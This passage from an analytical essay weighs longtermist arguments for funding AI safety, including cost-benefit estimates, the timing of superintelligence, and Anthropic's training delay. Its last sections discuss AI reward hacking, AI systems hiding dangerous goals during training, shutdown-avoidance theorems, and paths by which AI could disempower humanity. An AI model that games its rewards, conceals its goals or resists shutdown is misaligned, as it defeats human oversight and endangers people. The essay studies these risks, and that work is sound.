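Some critics are more worried about power. Crary (2023) describes a movement with pledges in the tens of billions, whose longtermist members want to prioritise threats to human civilisation. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, calls it "stealthily influential". If a few rich donors decide which risks matter and what kind of future to aim for, they are partly deciding for everyone else.

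Longtermists can say that ordinary politics also leaves out future people, since they can't vote. But that doesn't give donors authority to speak for them, especially when people disagree about what a good future would be. Large gifts to health programmes raise a similar problem, since foreign donors can shape another country's priorities. The problem seems more serious for longtermism, because the people donors claim to help can never object.

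Whether the stakes-sensitivity argument applies can depend on what the money funds. A grant for asteroid research imposes little on anyone, whereas a campaign to change AI law affects people who may disagree with it. If people have a right to a say in such decisions, bypassing them would violate a side-constraint, and the argument would no longer apply. Schmidt and Barrett argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Public institutions could make these decisions more openly, though governments would still need the support of voters who might prefer to spend the money on themselves.

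### Rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone

Many critics think that longtermism depends on utilitarianism or the total view, and that anyone who rejects those theories can dismiss it without studying the facts. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) examines what else these critics would have to deny. To reject longtermism whatever the facts, they must say that a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of greatly improving the lives of future people could never be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive now. Wilkinson assumes that the improvement would change which future people exist.

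Wilkinson starts without any risk. Suppose there are three people in each outcome, and a dash means that a person never exists:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| X | 50 | – | – | 80 | 80 | – |
| Y | – | 80 | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| Z | 80 | 50 | 80 | – | – | – |

W benefits Ann, who is alive now, while X benefits whoever would live in the future. A critic may say that X can't be better than W, because Ann is worse off in X and nobody is better off than they would otherwise have been.

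X has two people at 80 and one at 50, and so does Z. If it doesn't matter who has which life, X and Z are equally good. Z contains the same people as W, with Cara better off and nobody worse off, so Z is better than W. Therefore X is better than W too.

The critic could reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson then needs only the weaker assumption that we can always compare two outcomes with the same number of people. W and X share only Ann, who is better off in W; X and Y share only Dev, who is better off in X; and Y and W share only Ben, who is better off in Y. Under the critic's rule, we can't make things better by harming the one person who exists either way to benefit others who exist in only one outcome. W is then at least as good as X, X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as W, which is possible only if all three are equally good. But Z is better than W, so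 it must also be better than Y. This contradicts the rule, because Ben, the only person in both Y and Z, is worse off in Z.

To avoid this conclusion, the critic must deny that we can always compare outcomes with the same number of people, that improving someone's life while harming nobody makes an outcome better, or that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The first denial seems the least problematic, and people who think a world with an added happy life can't be compared with the original may already be willing to accept something like it.

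Wilkinson then adds risk by supposing that everyone in X could swap their place for a gamble. Ann would have 50 either way. Dev and Eve would each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a life above 30,050, and would otherwise have 50. Their expected welfare would be higher than 80, so if expected welfare is what matters to each person, the gamble is better for both of them and no worse for Ann. If it is also better overall, and X is better than W, then a 1 in 1,000 chance of a better future is better than the certain benefit to Ann. A critic could deny that any life could be that good or reject such gambles, but rejecting them leads to the problems with timidity.

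Wilkinson suspects that these drawbacks are worse than those of accepting longtermism, and that critics would do better to dispute the facts. His results make it harder to dismiss longtermism as a mistake only utilitarians could make. But they concern which outcomes and gambles are better, so they don't affect critics who deny only that we have a duty to choose the better ones. They also show only that some small chance of a better future could be worth more than a certain benefit now. Whether $100 for AI safety offers such a chance depends on how much it lowers the risk and how long humanity would then survive.

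## Applying longtermist premises to decisions about AI risk

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster may not need to settle these moral questions. Such a disaster could kill billions of people alive now, and governments already pay to prevent deaths. Shulman and Thornley work out what the United States should spend if future generations do not matter at all in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

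### The case for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

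They propose a programme that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. World population will stay below nine billion for the decade, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of all people. A 0.1-point cut therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
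2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation values each life saved in this way at $7 million or more, so the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more realistic. Assuming that cut, a typical official value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

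The least supported input is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. That is only a judgement, but the programme would still break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The AI part costs at most $10 billion, so it would break even if it cut the total risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

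This does not show that an impartial donor should choose AI safety over bed nets. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. Either figure is good value for a government that will pay $7 million to save a citizen, but bed nets save a life for around $4,000. The AI part of the programme may be much better value than the whole, though Shulman and Thornley do not estimate it separately.

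### What longtermism adds for governments

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument would justify policies so extreme that voters would remove a government that adopted them. If the loss of future generations were overwhelmingly bad, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies, or to build underground colonies whose residents never leave.

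They also argue that it would gain little over a government that followed cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against extinction already pass that test and additional measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escaped pathogen destroys civilisation. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25.

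The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive. A refuge that let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save almost nobody else, but could prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey the paper cites, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the question drew attention to long-term consequences.

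Their claim that the two policies would reduce existential risk by almost the same amount is plausible for spending decisions, but harder to defend for decisions about how fast to develop AI, where people alive now bear the burden of caution and most of the benefit may go to people not yet born.

### Four outcomes on three moral views

Moral views differ on which outcomes are catastrophic, though discussions of AI risk often treat every catastrophe as equally bad. The table compares four outcomes with one in which safe AI arrives without delay. The person-affecting column uses the simplest version of that view, which counts only people alive now.

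| Outcome | Total view | Person-affecting view | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successors | Loses the entire future, which is an enormous loss if that future would have been good | As bad as 8.2 billion early deaths | The deaths are bad, but the missing happy lives are no loss and nobody suffers later |
| Takeover by AIs that may be conscious | Anything from worse than extinction to better than human survival, depending on how many AIs there are and how well they live | Bad for the people they kill or rule; the AIs' own welfare does not count | The same harm to people, plus any suffering among the AIs; happy AIs are no reason to want it |
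| Permanent human dictatorship | Better than extinction if most lives are still good, worse if most are bad | Bad for those who live under it now | Possibly the worst of the four, if the regime keeps producing miserable lives |
| Safe but delayed AI | A very small loss | A serious loss for everyone who dies waiting | A loss for those who die waiting, which preventing later misery could outweigh |

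The views differ most on takeover by conscious AIs. On the total view, preventing a takeover is worth less if the AIs would have good lives. If their future would be half as good as humanity's, then on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 for AI safety is worth 50 lives instead of 100, which is still 2,000 times as much as $100 for nets. But if the AIs were happy and a thousand times as numerous as humans would have been, the takeover would be better on the total view, apart from any doubts about whether they were conscious. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the total view. On the person-affecting view, whether the AIs are conscious makes no difference.

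The dictatorship row affects the choice between kinds of safety work. A technique that makes AI systems obey their owners lowers the chance of an AI takeover, but it might also help a small group hold power permanently. A donor who accepts the asymmetry should therefore consider both whether people could control the system and who those people would be. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays give a similar reason to work on the concentration of power.

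### Speed against safety

The last row of the table concerns how much added safety would justify delaying advanced AI. Suppose that safe advanced AI would end all deaths and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people now die each year, so about 0.7% of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay. On average, the delay would save more of them than die during it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

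If we also count the 10¹⁴ future lives of the restricted estimate, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.00006 percentage points, because sixty million is 0.00006% of that number. Someone who counts future people in full should therefore accept the delay for less than a ten-thousandth of the risk reduction that someone who counts only living people would require.

This simple calculation leaves out a great deal. AI might cure only some causes of death. If it prevented half of all deaths, delay would do half as much harm, and the break-even point for living people would fall to about 0.4. Safe AI might also end poverty and make life much better, which would increase the harm from waiting. A delay may also fail to make AI safer, especially if one careful company stops and a less careful rival takes the lead.

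For a longtermist, the largest omission is that other dangers continue during the delay. Ord's 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics comes to about 0.03 points a year. If safe AI would remove that risk and so end the time of perils, each year without it exposes the whole future to another 0.03 points of risk, which is 500 times the break-even figure from deaths alone. A longtermist should then require a year's delay to cut AI risk by at least 0.03 points. This is still far below 0.7, but the two views now differ by a factor of about 25 instead of about 12,000.

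The yearly reduction in risk needed to justify waiting also depends on how large the risk is. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, safety research has to remove about 7% of that risk each year to justify waiting for the sake of people now alive. If the risk is 1%, research has to remove more than 70% of it within the year. With other dangers included, the longtermist requires reductions of only 0.3% and 3%, respectively. Longtermists and those who consider only people now alive agree that it is worth waiting while safety research is making fast progress on a large risk, but they disagree once progress slows.

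### Bostrom's two arguments about delay

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be best for the world if it lowered existential risk, because the future could be so long. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady level, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

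*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead asks when developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that critics often invoke. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes completely.

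In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance of disaster, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

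The 97% figure comes from comparing only two options, launching immediately and never launching, and from treating a small chance of an extremely long life as a fair exchange for the life one has, so it is not a recommendation. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When he accounts for this reluctance and for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay gets longer, but in most cases it is still only a few months or years.

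In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little and people keep dying. The longest delays are best when progress is slow but still useful. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly lowers it, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system becomes capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that developers can pause then, which may be very difficult for a company that has just built the most valuable technology in history and has rivals close behind.

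His models may also overstate the harm of a short delay. They use a death rate of one in 40 people per year, which fits an average of 40 more years of life. But the world's population is fairly young, and fewer than one in 130 people now die each year. The higher rate is reasonable over decades, as people now alive grow old. For a delay of a year or two, the 0.7% in the example above is a better estimate.

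Bostrom's conclusions from 2003 and 2026 are compatible, because he reaches them by counting different people. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to study the best timing for minimising existential risk but left it for later work. Answering a critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, although it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

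A related worry is that the people who decide whether to launch AGI may accept more risk than humanity should. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then do less good than expected, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

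### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the first stage of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

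Delaying one model does not delay AI in general by the same amount. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new leading model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

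The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. Its proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

The table applies the earlier example to these delays. It assumes that each delay would postpone the end of all deaths by its full length, and that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028. The last column adds the pandemic risk of 0.03 points a year.

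| Delay | Deaths while waiting | Break-even cut in AI risk, living people only | With 10¹⁴ future lives | With future lives and pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (Anthropic's training delay) | 330,000–490,000 | 0.005 points | 0.0000004 | 0.0002 |
| 37 days (14-day wait) | 6 million | 0.07 | 0.000006 | 0.003 |
| 126 days (60-day wait) | 21 million | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 60 million | 0.7 | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
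| 12 years (until 2040) | 720 million | 9 | 0.0007 | 0.4 |

Anthropic's training delay is easy to justify even if we count only people now alive. If the risk from AI is 10%, six weeks of extra work on security and alignment needs to reduce that risk by only one part in 2,000 to be worthwhile. Longtermist premises strengthen the case further.

Longtermist premises matter much more for the 12-year delay. Someone who counts only living people and puts the risk from AI at 5% should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the 9% of people who would die while waiting. A longtermist with the same estimate should accept the delay if it removed a tenth of the risk. If the risk were 20%, both could support the delay, provided that 12 years of research would remove about half of that risk. The 9% figure is a slight underestimate because the present population will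 age.

Amodei's critics mostly dispute his facts. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would find out if it could not.

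Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He earlier described Amodei as proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. If a cliff is nearby, the fact that Anthropic's delay sacrifices little does not show that the delay is enough.

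People can argue for similar policies without discussing future generations. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, weigh the dangers of automated AI research against lost benefits such as new cures. They recommend preparing now for a slowdown in case it is needed, using measures that would do little harm if the dangers are exaggerated. Such preparation has a low break-even point on every view in the table above, because it delays no cures unless a government decides to impose the slowdown.

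### Updating the 2021 inputs

The break-even figures show how much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile, but a donor still needs to know how large the AI risk is. The 2021 calculation used a deliberately cautious 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI at 5%. They also cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who puts the existential risk from AI before 2070 at more than 10%. The survey respondents' expertise in building AI does not make them good at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and slight changes in the wording of an earlier survey produced implausibly different answers.

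Estimates of when the danger will come have changed much more. The combined forecast in the 2022 survey gave a 50% chance that, by 2059, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how forecasts shifted in November 2026 after the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal research. METR found that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly with AI's help. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Thezvi puts the chance slightly below even. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

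If these forecasts are roughly right, most of the risk from AI falls within the next few years. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over a century, which would greatly understate what a government could gain by acting this decade. The donor would also have less reason to invest the money and wait for a better opportunity, because the main chance to affect the outcome may have passed by then.

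Spending on AI risk has also grown, which reduces how much an additional donation can achieve. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year, but they rely on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a single non-profit that works on existential risk from AI, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Governments and AI companies now fund safety research as well.

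Total spending of $1 billion a year would be about thirty times what the main foundation in the field spent when Greaves and MacAskill chose their inputs. If spending is now at that level, and each doubling does as much good as the one before, an extra $100 removes about one-thirtieth as large a share of the risk as it did in 2021.

| Inputs | Lives per $100, with 10¹⁴ future lives | Lives per $100, living people only |
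|---|---|---|
| 2021 inputs: 0.1% risk | 100 | 0.008 |
| 5% risk, 2021 effectiveness | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| 5% risk, one-thirtieth the effectiveness | 170 | 0.014 |
| Bed nets, direct effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The higher risk and the higher spending nearly cancel out. With both changes, AI safety is still thousands of times better than nets for a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives, but nets save nearly twice as many lives if the donor counts only living people. Fairly small adjustments to the inputs change the result for living people, and nobody has measured how much an extra dollar now achieves.

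### Whether AI systems will seek power

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found little sign that people who give high estimates of AI risk simply care more about the far future. They used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treated extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and speakers often leave their values unstated, but the result suggests that donors would do well to look at the causal argument.

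Carlsmith gives a leading version. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises, all about the period before 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, meaning that they make and carry out plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
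4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so its probability is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it. Carlsmith puts the first at 65%. To reach his total of 10%, the other five must have a combined probability of about 15%, or an average of 69% each. So someone can find every premise more likely than not and still reach a fairly low total.

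Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth premises, which rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different goals might all seek power because money, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of what else it cares about. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that a wide range of AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

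Supporters often point to training errors. Developers reward a system for something easy to measure, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. One program scored points when no dry tomatoes were visible, and it put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view. Systems can also learn the wrong goal. One that was trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

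Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they are much too small to support the conclusion. The examples come from simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when pursuing a task. Shulman and Thornley point out that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to behave well in training and hide those goals until it could achieve them. We would therefore expect good answers from both safe and dangerous systems.

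Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can reach one state by shutting down and either of two others by staying on, and the three states carry rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that capable agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

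Thorstad replies that counting possible goals is weak evidence of which goals training will produce. For example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never likely to acquire it. He also shows how easily the count changes. Replacing shutdown with a "Dreamland" of four harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep, puts four of the six end states in Dreamland, so most assignments of value favour going there. It is hard to believe that this relabelling would make a real system safe, or that the original count makes one dangerous.

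These objections show that the theorem does not prove AI will seek to disempower humanity. They do less damage to Carlsmith's argument, because he claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deploy a great many systems, a small fraction with dangerous goals might be enough to disempower humanity. The proof's failure is also not evidence that AI won't seek to do this, and donors still have to act on some estimate of the probability.

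If Thorstad persuades the donor that the fourth premise is ten times less likely, Carlsmith's 10% becomes 1%. With 10¹⁴ future lives and the lower effectiveness at $1 billion of yearly spending, $100 for AI safety is still worth about 33 lives. Nets would do better only if the risk were below about 1 in 130,000, and Thorstad does not show that it is that low.

The result changes if the donor also accepts Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils. If other dangers keep the total risk at 20% per century forever, surviving AI is worth only about 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. At a 10% risk from AI, $100 would then save about 0.17 lives, seven times as many as nets would. At a 1% risk, $100 would save about 0.017 lives, and nets would be the better choice.
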